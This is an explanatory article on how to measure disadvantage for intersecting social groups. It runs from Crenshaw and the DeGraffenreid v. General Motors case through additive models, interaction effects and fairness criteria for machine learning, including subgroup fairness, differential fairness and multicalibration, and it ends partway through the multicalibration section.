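# Measuring disadvantage in intersecting social groups without adding up the effects of separate attributes

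## Why a group's situation may not be the sum of its attributes

Everyone belongs to several social groups at once, based on characteristics such as race, sex, age, religion and disability. Some combinations of these carry a history of disadvantage that does not show up in the figures for each characteristic alone. The study of such combinations is usually called intersectionality. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), while writing about Black women in American courts, and it has since spread to sociology, public health and research on the fairness of algorithms. Standard statistical tools measure the effects of race and sex separately and add them, but the total may be a poor guide to what happens to Black women.

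### The General Motors case

Crenshaw's first example was a lawsuit over a General Motors (GM) car plant in St. Louis, described most fully in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 GM employed one Black woman at the plant, a janitor. The company conceded that until 1 May 1970 it kept all women off the assembly line, except in areas where it could send them home after nine hours without disrupting production. It blamed state laws that capped women's working hours and kept them away from moving machinery. One such area was the cushion room, which made seats and upholstery. Other women worked there, but no Black women did.

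GM then hired six Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. By late 1973, 155 of its roughly 8,500 workers were Black women, under 2 percent, in a metropolitan area where Black women made up nearly 22 percent of the population. When a recession followed, GM laid off the newest workers first under its agreement with the United Automobile Workers, and in January 1974 the workforce fell from 8,561 to 6,378. The layoffs covered workers hired after 24 May 1968, including every Black woman at the plant except the janitor.

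About a quarter of the workforce lost their jobs, including practically all of the Black women. Black women were still a small minority of the people GM laid off, at most about 155 out of some 2,180. The Council of Europe's *Preventing and Combating Intersectional Discrimination in Europe*, a recent study of the law in 46 countries, says that only Black women lost their jobs under the policy, but the appeal court's figures rule that out. Seniority could save some of the Black men and white women, because GM had been hiring them for longer, but it protected almost none of the Black women.

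Five of the Black women sued GM and the union under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination. They sought to represent all Black women whom GM had harmed, and argued that the seniority rule, though neutral on its face, continued the effects of the earlier exclusion.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled against the Black women who had sued GM. Judge Wangelin would not treat Black women as a class under the Civil Rights Act. He held that the suit could allege "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both". Combining them, he reasoned, would give the women a "super-remedy" that the Act's drafters had not intended, and would invite new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation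 and combination". The sex claim failed, partly because GM had hired women before the Act took effect, so Wangelin concluded that the seniority system was not perpetuating past sex discrimination. He thought the race claim was viable but wanted it joined to another race suit pending against GM. When the judge in that suit refused, Wangelin dismissed the race claim too. The appeal judges did not fully accept his reasoning. After two new Supreme Court opinions, they upheld part of the result on other grounds and sent the rest back to the district court.

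Crenshaw's account of the hiring history differs slightly from the appeal court's (she says GM hired no Black women before 1964, while the court says it hired one before 1970), but her argument does not depend on this difference. She wrote that the district court had used white women's employment as its "historical base". The court reasoned that GM did not discriminate by sex because it hired women, without taking into account that those women were white. This approach protects Black women only as far as their experience matches that of white women or of Black men. She acknowledged that other courts had decided otherwise, including a federal appeal court in 1980.

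Courts could also make the opposite mistake. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, another case Crenshaw discusses, a Black woman complained about promotions and wanted to use the figures for all women at the firm, which showed a large gap. The court refused because Moore had complained as a Black woman and might not represent white women. It left her with figures for only the Black women it considered qualified. The numbers were so small that promoting two Black women to supervisor would have brought the group up to its expected share. Statisticians who work with small groups face the same problem, because merging a group with others can hide its situation, as happened at GM, while separating it can leave too little data to prove anything, as happened at Hughes.

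Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where an injury can come from one direction, from another, or from several at once. She describes Black women as sometimes meeting the discrimination that white women meet, sometimes the kind that Black men meet, often both together, and sometimes discrimination as Black women, which is not the sum of the other two. This is a weaker claim than her best-known line, that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", which sounds like a prediction about totals. Adding can be adequate for some of these situations and useless for others, and finding out which requires looking at the group itself.

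### The basic terms in one example

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which discrimination is wrong or unlawful. Lawyers call these "grounds", but Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi caution in *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning* (2023) that the two terms do not match one to one. An intersecting group is all the people who share a particular combination of attributes; health researchers call it a stratum. White men are also an intersecting group, though few people describe them that way. Crenshaw wrote in a footnote that she knew of no court that had rejected a white man's claim of reverse discrimination because it combined race with sex.

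Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants and selects half of them:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| White women | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| Black men | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| Black women | 100 | 20 | 20% |

An additive model starts from a baseline and adds one separate effect for each attribute. With white men as the baseline, being a woman costs 10 points (60 to 50) and being Black costs 15 (60 to 45). For Black women the model therefore predicts

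60 − 10 − 15 = 35 percent.

The actual rate for Black women is 20%, but the separate effects predict 35%. The interaction is the difference between the two, 20 − 35 = −15 percentage points, or 15 fewer in work per 100 Black women than predicted. It can also be calculated by comparing the gaps between women and men. Women's rate is 10 points below men's among white applicants and 25 points below among Black applicants, a difference of 15 points. If the rates were compared on another scale, such as ratios instead of percentage points, the size of the interaction would change, and sometimes its sign would too.

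The additive model used the rates of three of the four groups. An analyst who sees only one attribute at a time knows far less. The selection rate is 55 percent for men and 42.5 percent for women, and 55.7 percent for white applicants and 36.7 percent for Black applicants. These four rates don't determine the Black women's rate even roughly, because the employer could have selected none of the 100 Black women, or all of them, without changing any of the four, as long as the numbers selected from the other groups changed to compensate. For example, selecting all 100 Black women, 10 Black men, 70 white women and 320 white men would produce the same four rates. The St. Louis court put itself in much the same position when it split the claim in two.

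Parity means that a chosen rate is equal, or approximately equal, between groups. The rate may be the selection rate, in which case computer scientists call it statistical parity, or an error rate, such as the share of creditworthy people whom a bank refuses. Kong (2022) writes in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* that most computer scientists who write about intersectional fairness mean parity across all the groups defined by combinations of attributes. Groups can lack parity even when the effects of their attributes are additive. If the employer had selected 35 of the Black women, the interaction would be exactly zero, but they would still be 25 points behind the white men.

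Real figures can be as lopsided as these invented ones. Kong cites Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's tests of face-recognition software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. Error rates ran from 0.0 to 0.3 percent for lighter-skinned men, 1.7 to 7.1 percent for lighter-skinned women, 0.7 to 12.0 percent for darker-skinned men and 20.8 to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women. Suppose we take the highest rates for lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men, whichever company they came from, and add each group's gap from lighter-skinned men. This predicts an error rate of only about 19 percent for darker-skinned women, which is lower than the actual rate for any of the three systems.

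### Passing on each attribute and failing on the combination

In the hiring example, checking race alone or sex alone would have revealed a disparity, though not the worst of it. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a case in which such checks would reveal none. A population is split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A classifier (a program that sorts people into accepted and rejected) accepts every Black man and every white woman and nobody else. It therefore accepts half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black people and half of the white people, which satisfies parity on each attribute even though no Black women are accepted.

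Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, meaning that a rule passes a parity test on each attribute alone but fails badly for their combinations. The name comes from drawing electoral districts that look fair on a map but reliably favour one party. An additive model that starts from white men, as before, fails here. White men have a rate of 0, being a woman adds 100 points and being Black adds another 100, so the model predicts an impossible 200 percent for Black women. Averaged over the population, neither attribute has any effect, so the whole pattern comes from their interaction.

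A classifier like this can arise without anyone intending it. A learning algorithm constrained only to produce equal rates by race and equal rates by sex can satisfy both constraints by offsetting a low rate for one intersecting group with a high rate for another, and it will do so wherever that reduces accuracy least. Kearns and colleagues found similar though less extreme violations when they ran standard machine-learning methods on real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later experiments in which models repaired with the usual techniques, such as reweighting the training data, often met the single-attribute constraints but still showed substantial violations for intersecting groups.

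GM's plant before 1970 somewhat resembles the toy case, since it employed women and Black workers but almost no Black women. It was not strictly a gerrymander, though, because a company that kept women off most of its assembly line would have failed any parity test on sex. The district court applied a much weaker test, asking only whether GM had hired women at all.

### Sequential, additive and intersectional discrimination

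Lawyers classify these cases by how the discrimination took place, not by whether the resulting rates add up. The usual scheme has three types. Fredman (2016) set them out for the European Commission in *Intersectional discrimination in EU gender equality and non-discrimination law*, but warned that the terminology is not settled.

Sequential discrimination happens on separate occasions and on different grounds. The Council of Europe's *Intersectionality and Multiple Discrimination* gives the example of a disabled woman who is discriminated against once because of her sex and another time because of her disability. A court can consider each incident separately. In additive discrimination, two grounds operate on the same occasion but each can be proved separately, as when someone harasses a gay woman both for being a woman and for being gay. Roy and colleagues give the example of a minimum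 height requirement for security jobs, which excludes more women than men and more people of some nationalities than of others, so women of those nationalities bear both disadvantages.

In intersectional discrimination, the grounds cannot be separated. Roy and colleagues give another example, a ban on headscarves for kindergarten teachers, which specifically affects Muslim women and not Muslim men or other women. The Council of Europe uses the example of a young Roma woman looking for work. Employers assume she is dangerous because she is Roma, about to have children because she is a woman, and inexperienced because she is young. Each of these prejudices also affects a larger group, but only young Roma women face all three together.

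Whether the interaction is zero is only a loose guide to whether discrimination is additive or intersectional. Roy and colleagues describe a hiring process with several stages, where an applicant may meet bias on one ground early and on another later. Suppose that in the 1,000-applicant example one stage passes women at five-sixths of the men's rate, and another passes Black applicants at three-quarters of the white rate. White women still end up at 50 percent and Black men at 45, while Black women end up at 37.5. That is 2.5 points above the additive prediction of 35, so the interaction is not zero, even though nobody in the process has treated Black women as a distinct group. The 20 percent for Black women in the table is much too low for two independent stages to explain, so something else must be at work. But the table does not show whether the cause is hostility to Black women in particular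 or, say, a difference in the jobs they applied for.

European law has been slow to recognise intersectional discrimination. Howard (2024), in *Intersectional discrimination and EU law*, recounts that the EU's Court of Justice did not follow its Advocate General in *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016), and Roy and colleagues cite the judgment as a sign of the court's resistance to the idea. The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 now explicitly names intersectional discrimination, and the European Court of Human Rights recognised it in a ruling against Russia in December 2024. Intersectional discrimination remains difficult to prove. The obstacles listed in the Council of Europe's study of member states include courts that insist on a comparable person from another group and official statistics that are not broken down by more than one ground.

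### What it means to preserve a group's history

The same study recommends a legal definition that refers to "patterns of group disadvantage", a phrase from South Africa's Constitutional Court for the systemic and structural disadvantages people suffer as members of a social group. These patterns build up over time, whereas a table of selection rates records one round of hiring. A call for a statistical method to preserve a group's historical characteristics could therefore mean any of three things.

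One approach is to give the group its own estimate. This method reports 20 percent for Black women rather than 35. At GM, it would have counted 155 Black women before the layoffs and one after, regardless of the totals for women or for Black workers. The group's history affects the estimate but can't be recovered from it. The rate would be the same 20 percent whether the employer had turned Black women away for decades or had opened last year.

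Another claim is that a group's place in a social hierarchy affects how a gap should be judged. If the labels in the table were swapped, so that white men had the 20 percent figure and Black women the 60 percent, a parity test would return the same result, because it measures the size of a gap and not which group is on which side. In Kearns and colleagues' toy case, too, white men fare exactly as badly as Black women, and the test flags both alike. Kong objects to ignoring which group is worse off, and argues that fairness researchers have concentrated on how categories such as race and sex intersect while neglecting the intersection of racism and sexism, the systems of oppression that make those categories matter. Accepting that objection doesn't remove the need for separate estimates, since a judgment about hierarchy has to be applied to some set of figures.

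The remaining possibility is to model the process that produced the group's position, which requires evidence about what would have happened under different conditions. The five women in St. Louis offered some evidence of this kind. Each said that if not for GM's practices, she would have applied between 1965 and 1967, early enough to be hired before the 1968 cut-off. The district judge dismissed these statements as "conclusory allegations".

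## The case for analysing attributes separately and adding their effects

The St. Louis court considered race and sex one at a time because of how it read the Civil Rights Act. Statisticians often do the same because most studies have too little data to estimate every combination of attributes separately. An additive model describes many groups with a few numbers. If the effects of the attributes do roughly add, the model's prediction for a small group may be more accurate than an estimate based only on that group's few records.

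### Six parameters or thirty-two

Suppose a study records five attributes and codes each as 0 or 1. The additive regression is

expected outcome = b₀ + b₁A₁ + b₂A₂ + b₃A₃ + b₄A₄ + b₅A₅

Here b₀ is the expected outcome for people coded 0 on every attribute. Each other coefficient is the change in that outcome associated with one attribute, whatever the person's other attributes are. With five binary attributes, this model has six parameters. The attributes define 32 groups, and a model with every interaction has 32 parameters: the same six, plus 10 for pairs of attributes, 10 for triples, 5 for sets of four and 1 for all five together. The larger model reproduces each group's average exactly, so it is no simpler than a list of the 32 averages.

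Real audits may involve more attributes than this. Molina and Loiseau (2022) say in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* that the law typically prohibits discrimination on 10 to 20 attributes. With 10 binary attributes, an additive model has 11 parameters, while a model with every interaction has 1,024. With 20, the counts are 21 and more than a million.

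With fewer parameters, each estimate draws on more people. If 1,000 people fall evenly into 32 groups, each group has about 31 members, and a selection rate near 50 percent has a standard error (the typical size of chance error) of about 9 percentage points. If a single attribute instead splits the sample in half, the difference between the two halves' selection rates has a standard error of about 3 points. Even *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026), which aims for fairness across intersecting groups, warns against simply turning every intersection into a new attribute, because the number of groups multiplies and each is left with too little data.

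Interactions are harder still to estimate. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman shows that in a balanced study, an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect (the average effect of one attribute). If the interaction is also half as large, a study needs 4² = 16 times as many people to detect it equally well. A study with an 80 percent chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10 percent chance of detecting such an interaction, and the interaction estimates that reach statistical significance average more than three times the true value. The factor of 16 drops to 4 if the interaction is as large as the main effect, and to 1 if it is twice as large.

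In the 1,000-applicant example, the gap between women and men is 12.5 points and the interaction is −15 points. If the applicants count as a sample of the employer's decisions, the gap has a standard error of 3.2 and the interaction has a standard error of 6.5, so the interaction could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to −28 points.

An additive regression on the same applicants estimates a penalty of 14.2 points for being a woman and 20.4 for being Black. These figures are larger than the 10 and 15 points obtained earlier from three of the groups, because the regression uses all four and the low rate for Black women raises both estimates. The model also lets an analyst say that women do about 14 points worse than men of the same race. A model with an interaction does not allow such a general statement, because the penalty is 10 points for white women and 25 for Black women. Gelman notes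 that with 0/1 coding the coefficient for sex then describes only the baseline category, here white applicants. An analyst who reports that coefficient as "the effect of being a woman" makes the mistake that Crenshaw found in the St. Louis judgment, even though the model includes the interaction.

### Results that belong to a named ground

An additive model divides a group's disadvantage by legal ground, such as sex or race. In the fitted model, Black women trail white men by 34.6 points, of which 14.2 are attributed to sex and 20.4 to race. A court can use the first figure for a sex claim and the second for a race claim. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, note that American and European law often accommodates claims on several grounds only if the claimant can separate them in this way.

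Policy makers also tend to consider one attribute at a time. In February 2026 Seema Malhotra, a British equalities minister, restated a commitment to make large employers report their ethnicity and disability pay gaps, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Disability and Ethnic Groups* (2026). An employer can calculate both gaps without examining combinations of attributes.

Recognising combinations also raises the question of how many to allow, which worried the St. Louis judge. Parliament limited claims to two characteristics from a list of seven in section 14 of the Equality Act 2010, *Combined discrimination* (2024). The claimant need not prove direct discrimination on each one separately. The limit allows 21 pairs, whereas allowing combinations of two or more would give 120. But the official online text of May 2024 still marks the section "Prospective", meaning that it was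 not in force. The Labour Party later promised stronger protection against dual discrimination, but Full Fact's *Is the government on course to introduce a new Race Equality Act?* (2026) found that the government had not formally introduced the legislation by 12 May 2026.

Not all American judges have treated the problem of limits as decisive. *The Race Plus Sex Theory of Discrimination* recounts the Jefferies case, in which the Fifth Circuit appeal court accepted a claim that combined race and sex. The judges reasoned that Congress had not clearly excluded such claims, and they would not leave Black women without a remedy. Ease of administration is a good reason to report results by ground, but it is not evidence that the harm divides that way. In the example, the actual gap between white men and Black women is 40 points, and the additive model misses 5.4 of those points, which can't be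 attributed to race or sex alone.

### When single-attribute rates are enough

Auditors often have reliable rates for each attribute but too little data to estimate rates for intersecting groups. Molina and Loiseau asked how much auditors can learn about those groups from the separate rates. To measure unfairness, they divide the highest group rate by the lowest for each possible decision and take the natural logarithm. The largest result is the intersectional unfairness. Zero means exact parity, and 1.1 means a threefold difference. The same calculation on one attribute gives its marginal unfairness.

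Under certain conditions the marginal figures determine the intersectional one. Write S for selection. Bayes' rule gives the rate for Black women as

P(S | Black, woman) = P(S) × P(Black, woman | S) / P(Black, woman)

Suppose that race and sex are independent among all applicants, so that women make up the same share of each racial group, and that they are also independent among the people selected. Both joint probabilities then split into separate factors for race and sex:

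P(S | Black, woman) = P(S) × [P(Black | S) / P(Black)] × [P(woman | S) / P(woman)]

By Bayes' rule again, the first bracket equals P(S | Black) / P(S), the selection rate for Black applicants divided by the average rate. The second is the same ratio for women. A group's relative rate is therefore the product of its attributes' relative rates, and because logarithms turn products into sums, the effects add on the log scale. If the average rate is 50 percent, and women and Black applicants each have a rate of 40 percent (0.8 of the average), Black women have a rate of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the average, or 32 percent. This calculation doesn't require a separate count of Black women. The two-stage employer described earlier, with one stage that disadvantaged women and another that disadvantaged Black applicants, would fit this pattern if race and sex were independent among its applicants.

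Molina and Loiseau concede that their conditions are almost never satisfied. For a yes-or-no decision, the conditions are stricter than they look, because the main version of the result also requires independence among the people rejected. In the example just given, women and Black applicants each have a rejection rate of 60 percent, 1.2 times the average. Under the product rule, the employer would therefore reject 72 percent of Black women and select 32 percent, which is impossible because the two figures add up to more than 100 percent. With two outcomes, all the conditions can hold only if at most one attribute makes a difference to the decision. The appendix to their paper gives a more useful version, which considers one outcome, such as selection, on its own.

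Independence among the applicants alone is not enough. The same appendix gives a counterexample that is a milder version of Kearns and colleagues' toy case. It has four groups of equal size, two with a rate of 75 percent and two with a rate of 25 percent. The average rate is 50 percent on both sides of each attribute, so every marginal measure is zero, yet the rate in two of the groups is three times the rate in the other two.

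### What the bounds cost

When independence fails, Molina and Loiseau offer a bound instead of an exact figure:

bound = (sum of the marginal log ratios) + 2√2 × s* / √δ

The quantity s* measures how far the groups' actual shares depart from the shares that independence would produce, both in the whole population and among people who received the same decision. It is zero only if both kinds of independence hold. The guarantee covers random comparisons, each made by drawing a decision, then drawing two people who received it, and comparing their groups' rates for that decision. A proportion δ of these comparisons may exceed the bound.

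The penalty is large: with δ at 0.1, each unit of s* adds about 8.9 to the bound, on a log scale where 1.1 means a threefold difference. In the 1,000-applicant example, race and sex are only mildly dependent, with s* at about 0.31, but the penalty still adds 2.77 to the marginal log ratios, which sum to 0.68. Converted back to a ratio, the bound guarantees that the two groups' rates differ by a factor of no more than 31 in 90 percent of comparisons. A second bound in the same theorem lowers this factor to about 13, which is still well above the largest ratio in the table, 3.

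The guarantee also exempts a tenth of comparisons from the bound. Because the employer selected so few Black women, only about 4 percent of the comparisons of selection rates involve a Black woman, so all of these could exceed the bound without breaking the guarantee.

Using the sum alone as an approximation, without the penalty, worked better in the tests. Molina and Loiseau trained a classifier to predict poverty using 2,458,285 records from the 1990 US census. They chose 12 sets of eight attributes, including sex, Hispanic origin and not speaking English at home, for which they could calculate the true intersectional unfairness from the full data. These values ranged from about 2 to 6 on the log scale, or ratios of roughly 7 to 400. They then drew samples of 100 to 2,000 records, 20 times at each size, and tried to estimate the true values from them.

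The sum of the marginal figures was reasonably close on average, and it stabilised much faster than a direct estimate that added a small artificial count to sparsely populated groups. At 2,000 records, the artificial count dominated the direct estimate, which barely changed when the true unfairness changed. A refinement did better still. It starts with single attributes and merges them step by step into combinations, each time choosing the merger with the smallest s*, as long as the sample has enough people in each combination. These results are good evidence for adding effects when there are many attributes and few records. The bounds did poorly, and Molina and Loiseau call them "not very effective".

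The approximation fails on their artificial data. They generated 12 random populations with ten attributes each, in which the differences between groups largely cancelled out when each attribute was taken separately, so the sum was close to zero whatever the true unfairness was. They left the sum off the plots.

### What the checks miss in the hiring example

Checks on one attribute at a time would catch this employer. The women's rate is 0.77 times the men's, and the Black applicants' rate is 0.66 times the white applicants'. Both ratios fall below the American four-fifths guideline, which treats a ratio under 0.8 as a sign of possible bias. A gap on one attribute also proves that the intersecting groups lack parity, because equal rates in every intersecting group would guarantee equal rates on each attribute (*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, 2025).

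The checks do much worse at showing who bears the disparity and how large it is. The table compares the actual rates with the additive regression and with the product rule, which uses only the single-attribute rates:

| Group | Actual rate | Additive regression | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 60% | 61.8% | 61.3% |
| White women | 50% | 47.6% | 47.4% |
| Black men | 45% | 41.4% | 40.3% |
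| Black women | 20% | 27.2% | 31.2% |

Both methods rank the groups correctly and come within five points for the three larger ones. For Black women, the regression's estimate is 7 points too high and the product rule's is 11 points too high. The regression is off by about seven applicants in every group, so its estimate is worst for the smallest group, because seven is a much larger share of 100 Black women than of 400 white men.

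A remedy aimed at the single-attribute rates could leave the rate for Black women unchanged. Suppose the employer still selects 500 people, but now takes 170 white men, 180 white women, 130 Black men and still only 20 Black women. Men, women, white applicants and Black applicants each have a selection rate of 50 percent. The employer passes both checks, but the rate for Black women is still 20 percent.

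### Whether additivity assumes the answer

The main objection to an additive model is that it fixes the interaction between attributes at zero before any data are examined. An analyst who fits only this model therefore cannot detect what Kanubala and Valera define as intersectional discrimination. *APFEx* (2025), which proposes a training method for intersectional fairness, similarly objects that the usual machine-learning techniques add a separate penalty for each attribute and miss bias that arises from the combination.

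Defenders can reply that additivity is a starting point that analysts can test against the data. They fit the additive model, add the interaction and check whether the fit improves. In the hiring example the interaction is 2.3 times its standard error, and chance would produce a result this large only about 2 percent of the time if the effects were additive. Kanubala and Valera's simulations show why it is difficult to do without an additive prediction. They generated loan decisions for 10,000 applicants at a time and applied four measures that compare outcomes across intersecting groups. The scores rose when they strengthened the separate effects of race and sex, and also when they strengthened only the interaction, so an analyst could not tell from a high score which was responsible.

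This reply holds only if the test has enough data to detect an interaction. With 100 applicants instead of 1,000, and the same rates, the standard error of the interaction would be about 21 points, and a true interaction of −15 would usually go undetected. Gelman rightly argues that researchers should not expect statistically significant interactions from studies of ordinary size, but should not assume that the interactions are zero either. Starting from additivity is safer when more of the inequality between real groups is additive. An analyst with little data can still use the additive prediction as a provisional estimate, provided that the group's own records can change it, as they do under shrinkage.

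## The case for requiring parity across every intersecting group

The employer that redistributed its places to pass the checks on race and sex still selected only 20 percent of Black women, because neither check applied to Black women as a group. The direct remedy is to require parity for every intersecting group as well. This rule works whether or not the effects of race and sex add up. Another reason to favour it, given by Kearns and colleagues, is that an auditor can check group rates without assumptions about the population, whereas a rule such as "treat similar people similarly" requires deciding who counts as similar.

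Researchers limit the parity rule to groups that have a simple definition in terms of protected attributes, such as "Black and a woman". If the rule covered every possible set of people, any imperfect classifier would violate it by being unfair to the people it misclassified, a set nobody could have named in advance. Researchers also have to decide how to measure departures from equality and how large a departure to allow.

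### Weighting each gap by the group's size

Kearns and colleagues' standard, subgroup fairness, compares each group with the average and multiplies the gap by the group's share of the population:

violation = group's share × |group's rate − average rate|

A classifier meets the standard if no group's violation exceeds a chosen limit, γ (gamma). In the 1,000-applicant example the average rate is 50 percent:

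| Group | Share | Gap from average | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.4 | +10 points | 0.04 |
| White women | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Black men | 0.2 | −5 points | 0.01 |
| Black women | 0.1 | −30 points | 0.03 |

Multiplying a group's violation by 1,000 gives the number of places it gained or lost compared with the average rate. White men received 40 more places than they would have at that rate, and Black women received 30 fewer. White men therefore have the largest violation, although the rate for Black women is much further from the average. If a regulator set γ at 0.03, the employer could comply by moving ten places from white men to Black men. No group defined by race, sex or both would then have a violation above 0.03, but the rate for Black women would still be 20 percent.

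The standard detects the redistribution that the single-attribute checks missed. After the redistribution, every single-attribute violation is zero, but each of the four intersecting groups has a violation of 0.03.

The gaps are weighted by group size because a small group's rate can have a large chance error, and multiplying the gap by the group's small share of the population shrinks that error too. Kearns and colleagues show that the data needed to estimate all the violations to a given precision grow only in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of groups doubles with each new binary attribute. Critics reply that the weighting leaves small groups unprotected.

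The same formula works for error rates. To compare false positives (people the classifier wrongly labels positive), an auditor applies the formula only to people whose true label is negative. The group's share is then the proportion of the whole population who belong to the group and have a negative true label.

### Training against an auditor

Checking groups one by one soon becomes impractical. Ten binary attributes produce 1,024 full combinations, or 59,048 groups if partial combinations such as "Black women of any age" also count. With numerical attributes, there may be infinitely many groups.

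Kearns and colleagues turned the audit into a prediction problem, in which the auditor tries to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the decisions are independent of those attributes, no rule will predict them better than a constant guess. If some rule does better, the people it picks out, or everyone else, form a group with an unusual rate. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding such a group is as hard as a well-known learning problem. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve it in a reasonable time for every dataset, even when the groups are simple combinations of attributes. Ordinary regression often works in practice, but it isn't guaranteed to find the worst group.

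To train a classifier that meets the standard, they set up a game between two programs:

1. The learner chooses the classifier with the lowest total of prediction errors and fairness penalties.
2. The auditor looks for the group with the largest violation. If it exceeds γ, the auditor places a penalty on it.
3. The learner responds to the average of all the penalties so far, and the auditor to the average of all the classifiers so far.

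Suppose γ is 0.02 and the auditor checks only the four intersecting groups in the hiring example. It first penalises the surplus for white men. If the learner moves 20 places from white men to white women, both groups now have a violation of 0.02, and the auditor next penalises the violation for Black women, which is still 0.03. The auditor checks all four groups, so the learner can't shift the disparity to one that goes unchecked. The game ends with a collection of classifiers, and the system picks one at random for each decision.

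One version of the game provably comes close to the best possible result in a manageable number of rounds if both programs can solve their own steps. Kearns and colleagues tested a simpler version, whose guarantee holds only as the number of rounds approaches infinity. They used data on 1,994 American communities, each with 122 features, to predict which were in the top 30 percent for violent crime. They treated 18 attributes as protected, mostly racial statistics such as the percentage of Black residents. Most runs stabilized within about 8,000 rounds.

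Always predicting "low crime" would be wrong 30 percent of the time. The trained classifiers' error ranged from about 12 percent with a violation of 0.025 to about 21 percent with no violation. Complete parity therefore roughly halved the improvement over always predicting "low crime". These early results are weak evidence about discrimination against people because each record was a whole community and because Kearns and colleagues measured both error and fairness on the training data.

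### Limiting the ratio between any two groups

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, dropped the weighting and compared the groups directly. Their standard, differential fairness, requires that for every outcome y and every pair of groups g and h,

e^−ε ≤ P(y | g) / P(y | h) ≤ e^ε

The smallest ε (epsilon) that meets this condition is the log ratio that Molina and Loiseau call intersectional unfairness, so zero again means exact parity. The American four-fifths guideline corresponds to ε = −ln 0.8, or about 0.223. In the hiring example, white men's selection rate is three times Black women's, which gives ln 3, or about 1.10. Black women's rejection rate is twice white men's, which gives ln 2, or about 0.69. ε is the larger figure, 1.10. It would still be 1.10 if the employer had received ten applications from Black women and selected two.

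The ratio of rejection rates can also determine ε. Foulds and colleagues describe an employer that hires everyone who scores above 10.5 on a test. One group averages 10 and the other 12, both with a standard deviation of 1. About 31 percent of the first group pass and 93 percent of the second, a ratio of three. But 69 percent of the first group fail and only 7 percent of the second, a ratio of about ten, so ε is 2.34. The four-fifths guideline covers only favourable outcomes, so it would not capture this larger ratio.

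A limit on the disparity between intersecting groups also limits the disparity for each attribute alone. The women's rate is a weighted average of the rates for white women and Black women, so it must lie between them. Combining groups therefore cannot widen the gap between the highest and lowest rates. In the hiring example, ε is 0.26 for sex alone and 0.42 for race alone, both well below the 1.10 for the intersecting groups.

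Subgroup fairness lacks this property because its violations can add up. Black men have a violation of 0.01 and Black women 0.03, which add up to 0.04 for Black applicants as a whole. With 10 binary attributes, an auditor using subgroup fairness must therefore check all 59,048 groups, while 1,024 are enough for differential fairness.

The formula also limits what an outsider can learn about a person's race or sex from a decision. White men outnumber Black women by 4 to 1 among applicants and by 12 to 1 among those selected. Learning that someone got the job therefore triples the odds that the person is a white man rather than a Black woman, and this factor of three is e^ε. If ε were small, the decision would reveal little.

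Foulds and colleagues want near-equal outcomes because they attribute most differences in measured merit or risk to unfair social processes. They offer variants for people who don't share this assumption. One subtracts the ε of the training data, so it measures only the disparity the algorithm adds. Another calculates ε separately within each category of some legitimate factor and reports the largest value. In the hiring example, this would mean comparing applicants for the same job, in case Black women had applied for more competitive jobs.

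### What parity cost in the early tests

Foulds and colleagues trained classifiers on two standard datasets. One, Adult, contains American census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The other contains records of defendants assessed by COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, and is used to predict who will reoffend. The table shows results for classifiers trained with no fairness constraint and for those trained with the strictest target for each standard. The last column converts ε into the largest ratio between any two groups' rates.

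| Data | Training | Accuracy | ε of the decisions | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | No constraint | 83.9% | 2.12 | 8.3 |
| Adult | Subgroup fairness | 83.5% | 1.84 | 6.3 |
| Adult | Differential fairness | 81.1% | 1.60 | 5.0 |
| COMPAS | No constraint | 70.0% | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| COMPAS | Subgroup fairness | 69.0% | 0.83 | 2.3 |
| COMPAS | Differential fairness | 68.6% | 0.21 | 1.2 |

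On COMPAS, requiring differential fairness brought the decisions within the four-fifths guideline and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. On Adult, it lowered accuracy by twice as much and still left a fivefold ratio between groups. The Adult result looks much better when measured on predicted probabilities, with ε falling from 1.65 to 0.43. But an employer or a bank acts on yes-or-no decisions, and two groups can have similar average probabilities while far fewer members of one group cross the threshold. A low ε in training therefore doesn't guarantee that the decisions will be close to parity.

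### Accurate predictions for every group

A different standard requires equally trustworthy predictions instead of equal outcomes. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, an event happens to about 30 percent of the people given a 30 percent chance of it. Calibration for a large group can hide poor treatment of some of its members. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, imagine a lender whose algorithm gives everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan. The prediction may be right on average, but it penalises the members who would repay.

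Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a large collection C. For any group in C and any predicted value v, the average true probability among members who receive the prediction v must be within α of v. The definition allows exceptions covering up to a fraction α of each group. The groups may overlap, and they may depend on any recorded information, not only protected attributes.

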